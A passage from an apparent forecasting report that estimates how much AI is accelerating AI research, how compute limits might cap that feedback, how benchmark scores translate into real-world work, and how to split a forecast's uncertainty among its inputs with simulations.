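researcher speed-up = (increase in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

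If researchers spent half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. This result hardly changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers must have spent less time coding while producing eight times as much code. AI must therefore have sped up coding more than eightfold, which freed a lot of time for other work.

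Extra code that does little for research is a bigger problem. In METR's early experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most critical code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers also build things they would not have written by hand, such as a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 times, excluding any help with work other than coding.

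### TasteVal and research judgement

Writing code faster helps less if AI can't choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests that ability with eight open-ended research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Each run stops after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that matches the best human expert on a task with half the experimental compute scores 2.

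Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This matters for Davidson's second step because a researcher who needs half as many experiments gets twice as much from the same chips.

In the same runs, the final quality of the results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both findings can be true because, where more experiments add little to a score, a slightly better score is equivalent to a large saving in compute. A forecaster who uses only the 3-month figure will therefore expect research results to improve much faster than they have on these tasks.

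TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other human researchers reach an estimated 77%. Models' judgement may differ for research on making models more capable, but in August 2026 they still seemed worse at choosing a research direction than at pursuing one.

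### From a doubled pace to faster labor

For overall progress to go twice as fast, researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates the speedup required. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats the index as a measure of effective compute, so that a doubled slope means effective compute grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms supply only part of that growth, and training compute, which did not speed up, supplies the rest. If algorithms supply a share a of normal progress, and AI makes overall progress S times as fast, then

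speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + (S − 1) / a

With S = 2, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if their share is one half, and 2.5 times as fast if it is two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of the figure above, or 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times.

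The table shows how much the estimated speedup depends on these choices. Its last column uses a labor exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so experimental compute matters more.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Share of progress from algorithms | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labor speed-up, exponent 0.5 | Labor speed-up, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | two-thirds | 2.1× | 4× | 11× |
| 1.7× | half | 2.4× | 6× | 19× |
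| 2× | two-thirds | 2.5× | 6× | 21× |
| 2× | half | 3× | 9× | 39× |

Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labor speed-up has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the speed-up may need to be about 10 times, though it could be substantially more or less. A speed-up of 10 times means the same people work ten times as fast, which is more useful than having ten times as many people because larger teams lose time to coordination.

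Cotra notes that a speed-up of 10 times is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but surveys of this kind tend to overstate, so the match is weaker support than it seems. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times comes from the second quarter. If the extra 1.5 doubled over the next five months, the speed-up would have reached 4 by the autumn, which is the low end of Cotra's range. The low end of METR's range requires a much smaller speed-up. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI causes 80% of the increase, and algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, a labor speed-up of about 1.8 is enough. A forecaster who doubts that researchers are working four times as fast should therefore also favor the lower part of METR's range.

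### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds the feedback into a simulation. In August 2026 it also used a simple extrapolation, in which the speed-up in coding, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, assumed a starting speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. He also assumed that at a speed-up of 20, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. After subtracting one, the rise is from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for reaching that point is May 2028.

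METR's assessment surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive simulation had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Others had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they apply to only one of the compute scenarios.

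| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff-reported labor speed-up | Mid-2028 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent results would be. The first method also treats 1.7 as known, discarding every run that doesn't match and keeping runs to which the model had given a very low probability. Suppose instead that METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the speed-up is at least 1.7 as if it is lower. A 4% prior probability then rises to 29%, and most of the weight stays on slower runs. Someone who trusts METR's private evidence more, or who thinks the old model was wrong,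 would raise the probability further. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth than most of the remaining runs had, the simulation's forecast moved later.

### How compute could limit the feedback

Davidson accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings strengthened Davidson's belief in the first step, since research labor grew a great deal while the index gained only about two years' worth of points. They are weaker evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating. They count against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps without more compute, but a limit on progress at several times today's pace would not have shown up yet.

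A small example shows why. Cotra's square-root rule has no upper limit, so enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Suppose instead that the two are harder to substitute:

speed-up of algorithmic progress = (0.5 × L^(−0.5) + 0.5)^(−2)

L is the labor speed-up, and experimental compute follows its old path.

| Labor speed-up | Algorithmic progress, square-root rule | Algorithmic progress, compute limits research |
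|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0× | 1.8× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.3× |
| 100× | 10× | 3.3× |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 4× |

The two rules differ by a factor of three at a labor speed-up of 100, but no available measurement could tell them apart at a speed-up of 4. If algorithms account for half to two-thirds of progress, the second rule caps overall progress at 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, however good the AI researchers become.

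Other limits could add to this one. For example, some algorithms depend on larger training runs. New methods also improve a model only after it has been trained, and the AI Futures Project found in August that accounting for this delay makes very fast acceleration less likely. The cost of AI labor is also rising. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most reached about $7,500 of use a day in August, double the level five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price, this use can double only a few more times.

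METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it is not confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. METR's finding makes a bottleneck in 2027 seem less likely, but a three-year forecast also covers 2028 and 2029.

### What the feedback does to a three-year forecast

The example below starts at the end of 2026, with Anthropic's index rising 30 points a year, twice the old pace of about 15. The factor by which AI speeds up AI research went from little more than 1 to about 1.7 while the index rose about 30 points. If that continued, the factor would double about every 40 points. The example assumes that all other causes of progress stay the same.

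| Assumption | Gain by mid-2027 | By end of 2027 | By mid-2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old pace | 8 | 15 | 23 | 45 |
| Pace stays at twice the old one | 15 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Feedback continues, limit at 3 times the old pace | 17 | 40 | 62 | 130 |
| Feedback continues, limit at 10 times the old pace | 17 | 42 | 87 | 310 |
| Feedback continues without a limit | 17 | 42 | 87 | no finite value |

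In the last row, the index reaches infinity in late 2028. This is physically impossible, so the result shows only that some limit must apply before then and that the forecast depends on which one. It is also unclear what tasks a model with the largest finite gains could do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were 22 points apart, and no existing benchmark could measure a model 310 points above today's best.

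A simulation should draw the current speed-up, AI's share of it, its growth rate and its limit separately, then apply them to the pace of progress before October 2025. Applying them to the recent pace would count AI's help twice. The limit should also depend on the compute scenario, because tighter financing would leave fewer chips for experiments.

### Observations that could separate the cases

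It will take at least a year to tell from the index alone whether the feedback is continuing. By mid-2027, continued feedback adds only 2 points more than a steady doubled pace, which is well within the error on one model's score. By the end of 2027 the difference is at least 10 points, which should be visible in the scores of several models from the same laboratory. Distinguishing a low limit from a high one will take until about mid-2028.

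Comparing the labor speed-up with the pace of progress could give an earlier answer. If staff at a laboratory report ever larger speed-ups while its index keeps rising at 30 points a year, limited compute or harder ideas are probably offsetting the extra labor. If the index rises faster as the speed-ups grow, the feedback is working. This comparison needs better surveys than Anthropic's early ones, with larger samples, finer answer options and the same wording each time. A laboratory could also compare projects that need little compute with projects that need a lot. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI should speed up the low-compute projects much more.

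We can test nostalgebraist's explanation by looking at other companies. OpenAI and Google also have strong coding agents, so if AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress at those two companies should speed up again during 2027. If they stay on the trend they have followed since 2024, a late gain from reinforcement learning becomes more plausible. Savings in compute matter for the forecast only if they lead to better research, so the quality of final results on TasteVal would also have to start rising faster.

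The AI Futures Project's forecasts will also be testable soon. Its filtered simulation gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, and most of its simpler methods give dates in the second half of that year. If Anthropic's models still can't make major contributions to training on their own by the end of 2027, the fastest of these paths will be wrong, whatever the index shows.

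## Converting benchmark scores into performance on real work

A projected benchmark score for the end of 2029 isn't enough to predict what a model will do at work. The model may have seen similar questions in training, or an automatic grader may miss faults that a user would notice. Benchmarks also leave out many complications of real jobs, and a model with a good average score can still fail unpredictably. Even a reliable model changes little until people reorganize their work around it. Researchers have measured each of these problems, mostly in programming, so forecasters can use this evidence to convert scores instead of applying a general discount.

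### Familiar questions and new ones

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. The models' training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws no more than about three months old. On that version, Astra scored 39% and Sol scored 5.5%.

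The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination (test material leaking into the training data) may not explain all of the 61-point drop. The new version also changes the estimate of progress. Astra gained 21.5 points on the old version and hit the ceiling, while on the new one its success rate was seven times Sol's. Forecasters should prefer tests whose material is newer than the models or is kept private.

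### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code), and a program runs tests on it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether maintainers, the people who run such projects, would accept the changes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

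Maintainers don't always agree with one another. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests, because they were badly written, broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

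The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the faults, so the 24 points reflect how models perform when working alone, not the most they could achieve.

### Tests built from paid work

Other tests are based on paid jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them.

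| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare with human work |
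| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval means that experts preferred its work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons and called it a tie in 14%. The tasks are much tidier than office work because the instructions contain everything the model needs and there is no client to consult. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people could delegate isolated tasks, but would not show that AI can do a whole job. OpenAI lists no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval. That version ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how often they match a professional.

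APEX-Agents deliberately includes duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. Its tasks take people less time than GDPval's, yet the best score was much lower. The irrelevant files may be part of the reason, but the people who wrote the tasks also revised them to be hard for AI. Running the same tasks with and without those files would isolate their effect.

The Remote Labor Index has the strongest claim to realism because freelancers had already completed every project for a paying client. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that half the projects took 11.5 hours or less and that the average price was $633. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Scores are based on 230 projects that the benchmark's developers keep private.

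The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 achieving the top score. The benchmark has so few projects that chance alone makes that score uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. Early runs had a one-hour limit, whereas the latest models had up to 24 hours, more software and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount.

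The index shows how badly a conversion can fail when models change. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The Center then applied the judge to newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

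In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to see that the model is crude, and the AI judge is weak at operating that kind of software. The judge still ranked the language models in nearly the right order, so it could help a forecaster compare them, but not estimate what share of projects clients would accept.

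A projected time horizon of several months in software doesn't directly estimate how well models will do on these projects, because their success rate doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models finish in minutes some art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Reliability over many steps

A real task often has several steps that must all succeed. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

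| Number of steps | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Raising success per step from 95% to 99% raises success on a ten-step task from 60% to 90%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only four points, and many people would already consider it nearly saturated at 95%. Much of the improvement that matters for long tasks can happen after that point.

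Signal65, a commercial analyst firm, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completes 98.6% of single office jobs, which compounds to about 93% for a workflow of five jobs. In the hardest role, IT support and administration, the estimate is about 90% because those workflows also require the model to retrieve information. A company that runs ten thousand single jobs a month would still have to catch about 140 failures each month.

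Repeated attempts at the same task rarely fail independently. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. If the attempts had been independent, 0.02% of tasks would have remained unsolved instead of 0.8%, so some tasks must be much harder for Astra than others. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) made 63 runs of Fable 5.1 on 21 web programming tasks. It succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures.

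Long tasks succeed more often when failures are concentrated in a few tasks. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole task could be anywhere from 60%, if failures are independent, to 95%, if they all occur in the same one task in twenty. Recovering from errors also helps. An agent that notices and repairs four out of five errors raises its success rate per step from 95% to 99%. A forecaster who raises a benchmark score to the tenth power will therefore often be too pessimistic, and needs tests of whole tasks to find out by how much.

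### Trials with working programmers

Trials with people at work include the effort of explaining a task to an AI and correcting the result. In METR's randomized trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

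That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include zero, and reluctance to work without AI probably biased both estimates downwards. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated how much this selection could matter. Under assumptions chosen to favor a large effect, the speed-up was 20%, compared with an overall estimate of 6% from the trial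 itself. That correction depends on guesses about tasks nobody timed, and it is weak evidence about the stronger agents of late 2026.

### Twice the pull requests, 30% more releases

Two field studies from 2026 followed much larger numbers of programmers but did not assign tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

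He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 of the increase in output to developers' own use of AI. They estimated this by comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with colleagues' output in the same month. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so they can't determine how much of it AI caused. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. The top quarter of developers by AI use roughly tripled their output in nine months, while light users gained nothing. If more productive developers choose to use AI more, this comparison overstates what a light user would gain by using it as much.

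The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the company didn't reach its target by splitting work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. However, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The stable reversion rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain may not lead to reversions.

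*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when AI use was less common. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone. The increases were smaller for measures closer to the finished product.

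| Output | After adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The number of new apps also rose on most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Part of the shortfall in releases arises because agents that work alone cannot publish software directly. The researchers therefore calculated no effect of those agents on releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

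The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages of the same process. Both found that pull requests increased about twofold or more, but the study by He and colleagues did not count releases or users. A company that publishes one update a month can put 40 changes into it instead of 20, which doubles its pull requests and leaves its releases unchanged. Counting releases can therefore understate the gain in useful software, while counting pull requests can overstate it. The company that He and colleagues studied was also unusually favorable to AI, with unlimited access to commercial tools and many new projects.

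Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by how poorly extra code substitutes for human work such as testing and review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises 2.8-fold and human work stays the same, output rises 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the capacity for human work grew by half alongside the 2.8-fold rise in code, output would rise 80%. The weights are invented, but the calculation shows why a better code generator might barely change releases until companies find more reviewers or let AI review the code.

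### Entering the conversion in a forecast

The ten-step task can serve as an example. Suppose the projected score is 99% per step according to an automatic grader, but the grader passes some faulty work. Then

success on the whole task = (s × c)¹⁰

where s is the score per step and c is the share of passed steps that really are sound. If c is 100%, the model completes the task 90% of the time. If c is 96%, real success per step is about 95%, and the model completes the task 60% of the time. A simulation should draw s and c separately in each run.

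In this example, the conversion matters more than the score. With c at 98%, an error of half a point in s, in either direction, moves success on the whole task to between 70% and 78%. With s at 99%, a range for c from 96% to 100% moves it to between 60% and 90%. Measuring c to within that range takes a lot of human review. If experts examined 100 passed steps and found two faulty ones, the 95% interval for c would run from about 93% to 99.5%, and success on the whole task could be from 44% to 86%.

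The range for c should also allow it to change by 2029. The AI judge for freelance projects matched the success rate from human grading on the systems used to adjust it, then overestimated the rate for newer systems by a factor of two to three. Its error on the earlier systems alone would have made it look almost exact. Fitting the conversion to older models and checking it on later ones gives a better estimate of the error. The simulation should usually draw c once per run and use that value for every year, because a grader that is too lenient in 2027 will probably still be too lenient in 2028.

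General scores are an even less direct guide to particular kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index of Artificial Analysis (2026). On the Artificial Analysis test of multi-week office projects, Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol, which corresponds to winning about 63% of comparisons between them. On the Artificial Analysis version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 points lower, which corresponds to winning 44%. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have put less work into each one. A conversion from the general index should give a range wide enough to include both results.

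The score and the conversion also have to come from the same testing setup. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's results and 69% in Artificial Analysis's version, while Sol scored 18.1% and 60%. Applying a conversion fitted to one version to a score from the other would give a meaningless answer.

Correcting every score for every known difference between benchmarks and real work would count some differences twice. For example, human evaluators already grade the work in the Remote Labor Index, so its scores need no further correction for lenient grading. The scores still need a correction for the back-and-forth with a client, which the projects leave out. The best starting point is the benchmark closest to the work in question, because its scores need the fewest corrections.

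### Whether the gap is closing

Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at real work. The best success rate on freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year, though better testing conditions contributed. In METR's review of pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which automatic tests tend to miss. METR's trials of developers using AI first found a 19% slowdown and later a probable speed-up. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written reached about 90% without a rise in reversions.

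Progress on work tasks also seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found mostly gradual gains across many tasks and little sign of abrupt jumps in a few. This makes it less likely that benchmark gains come only from a narrow set of skills, at least for written work.

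Other results suggest that the gap persists or is widening. In METR's review, the rate of acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores. This is weak evidence, because the standard error is 5.5, and among models that set a record at release the difference falls to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1. The AI judge's overestimates are stronger evidence that automated grading can rate newer models higher than a client would.

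Benchmarks have also understated what models can do. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. A company that deploys the model will probably use a setup closer to OpenAI's, so the higher score is the better guide to what it can do in practice.

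Faulty tests can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write a test for one specific change, so the test can reject a different solution that also works. This doesn't seem to have distorted METR's comparison much. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the automatic tests and found that the grader had rejected valid work in only one of 27 problems.

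Whether the gap is closing can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an automatic score rises from 90% to 98% while the share of work that users accept rises from 50% to 75%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 23, partly because the automatic score has little room left to rise. In log-odds, it widens from 2.2 to 2.8. A forecaster who extrapolates the shrinking gap in points may only be extrapolating an effect of the benchmark's ceiling. Because there is evidence on both sides, it is safer to center the forecast on the latest measured gap and let it shrink in some runs and grow in others.

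### Limits of the model and limits of organizations

Only some of these gaps reflect uncertainty about capability. Contamination makes outsiders misjudge what the model can do. Faults that a grader misses, confusion in a cluttered set of files and failures partway through a task come from the model and the software around it. Forecasters should include these in a capability forecast and state the tools, budget and number of attempts they assume.

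The number of reviewers, release schedules, staff training and customers' interest in new apps all affect how much useful software appears by the end of 2029. These factors depend on organizations and markets, so they would matter even if everyone knew exactly what the models could do. The company in He and colleagues' study had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Hiring more reviewers would have relieved that shortage without any change in the model.

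Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The estimated gain may be smaller in older codebases because old code is harder for a model to understand, or because the company wrote down too little about how it works. The comparison also doesn't separate the age of the code from the older technology it uses. Testing a model on the same old code with and without good documentation would show how much of the difference better documentation could remove.

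Models may also take over code review from people. That depends on whether a model can check code as dependably as an experienced engineer, which is a question of capability, and on whether a company lets it approve changes alone, which is a decision. A forecaster can assign a probability distribution to the capability and make the output forecast conditional on the decision, as with the compute scenarios. The 30% rise in releases belongs in that output forecast. A forecaster who used it to lower a projection of what models can do would be mistaking slow release schedules for weak models.

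## Combining the estimates and dividing up the spread

A forecaster can use one calculation to find both the range of the forecast and which input widens it most. The forecaster writes the result as a formula, gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, and has a computer draw many thousands of sets of inputs and calculate the result for each. These results give the range of the forecast. Comparing runs that share the value of one input shows how much of the spread comes from that input.

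### From a formula to a range

The example below forecasts how many times the time horizon will double in three years. It uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow, so the result is not a recommended forecast.

doublings = b × G + m

G = 3 × (c + a) + J

| Input | Meaning | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | Growth of training compute, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.5 | 0.15 |
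| a | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, in orders of magnitude a year | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| J | Gain from jumps over the three years, in orders of magnitude | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| b | Doublings of the horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute | 3 | 0.6 |
| m | Error in today's horizon, in doublings | 0 | 0.93 |

G is the growth of effective compute over the three years. The standard deviation measures how far draws typically fall from the mean. In a normal distribution, 80% of draws lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean and 95% within 1.96, so a forecaster can turn a published interval into a standard deviation. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is 3.6 doublings wide. Dividing that width by 3.92, which is twice 1.96, gives the standard deviation of 0.93 doublings in the last row. For growth factors, the forecaster takes logarithms first.

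One run of the simulation might draw 0.62 for compute, 0.40 for algorithms, 0.1 for jumps, 2.7 for b and 0.5 for the present-level error. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 1.02 + 0.1 = 3.16 orders of magnitude, and the horizon doubles 2.7 × 3.16 + 0.5 = 9.0 times, a factor of about 520. The computer repeats this with new draws and sorts the results, and the middle 80% form the 80% range.

This formula is simple enough to check by hand. The mean is 3 × 3.35 = 10.05 doublings, or one every 3.6 months, which matches the pace reported in November 2026. The spread is easiest to handle as a variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent amounts add up. For a product of two independent inputs,

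variance of b × G = (mean of b)² × variance of G + (mean of G)² × variance of b + variance of b × variance of G

The variance of G is 9 × (0.15² + 0.25²) + 0.5² = 1.015. The three terms are therefore 9.14, 4.04 and 0.37, and the present-level error adds 0.86, for a total variance of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 3.8 doublings. If we treat the result as normal, the 80% range is 10.05 ± 4.9 doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 36 to 31,000.

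A real forecast needs the simulation because some effects apply only in certain runs, such as a shortage of text or a limit on how far AI can speed up research. In its 2023 model, Epoch AI handled limits with the function

l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the value without a limit and l is the limit. When v is a tenth of l, the function hardly changes it. When v is three times l, the result is 95% of l. Forecasters should also look at the most extreme runs individually. Epoch AI had to fix a bug that gave absurdly low compute requirements in a small percentage of its runs, an error that is easy to miss in an average.

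The normal distribution is a poor fit for some inputs. In the illustration, it makes the gain from jumps negative in about a third of runs, although a laboratory would not adopt a method that made its models worse. A distribution with a 14% chance of a gain of 1.45 orders of magnitude and an 86% chance of no gain has the same mean and standard deviation. Using it instead would make the forecast more skewed but would not change the variance shares, because in this formula they depend only on the means and standard deviations.

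### First-order and total shares

The law of total variance divides the spread of a result Y according to what we know about an input X:

variance of Y = variance of (average Y for each value of X) + average of (variance of Y for each value of X)

Suppose we group the simulation's runs so that those in the same group have nearly the same rate of algorithmic improvement. The average number of doublings differs between groups, and the variance of those averages is the part of the total variance that algorithms explain. The variance within the groups is what would remain, on average, if we knew how fast algorithms will improve.

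The first-order share, also known as a Sobol index, is the explained part of the variance divided by the total. In the illustration, raising the growth of algorithmic efficiency by 0.1 a year adds 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 doublings over the three years, so a standard deviation of 0.25 in that growth produces a standard deviation of 2.25 doublings. Squaring this gives a variance of 5.06, which is 35% of the total variance of 14.4.

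An input's total share is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input. It includes interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, an error in b matters more in runs where effective compute grows a lot.

| Input | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (a) | 35% | 37% |
| Doublings per tenfold step (b) | 28% | 31% |
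| Jumps (J) | 16% | 16% |
| Compute (c) | 13% | 13% |
| Present level (m) | 6% | 6% |
| Sum before rounding | 97.5% | 102.5% |

The first column sums to 97.5%, and interactions between inputs account for the other 2.5%. The second column counts each interaction twice, once for each input involved. The two columns are close, so the inputs act almost separately. If an input's total share is small, a forecaster can fix that input at its mean with little effect on the spread. For example, ignoring the present-level error would narrow the 80% range only from ±4.9 to ±4.7 doublings.

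When a formula is too complicated to solve by hand, the pick-freeze method can estimate a first-order share from pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair use the same value of the chosen input, but every other input gets a new draw. The more the two results resemble each other across many pairs, the larger the share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this method to a model of AI research.

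### Inputs that move together

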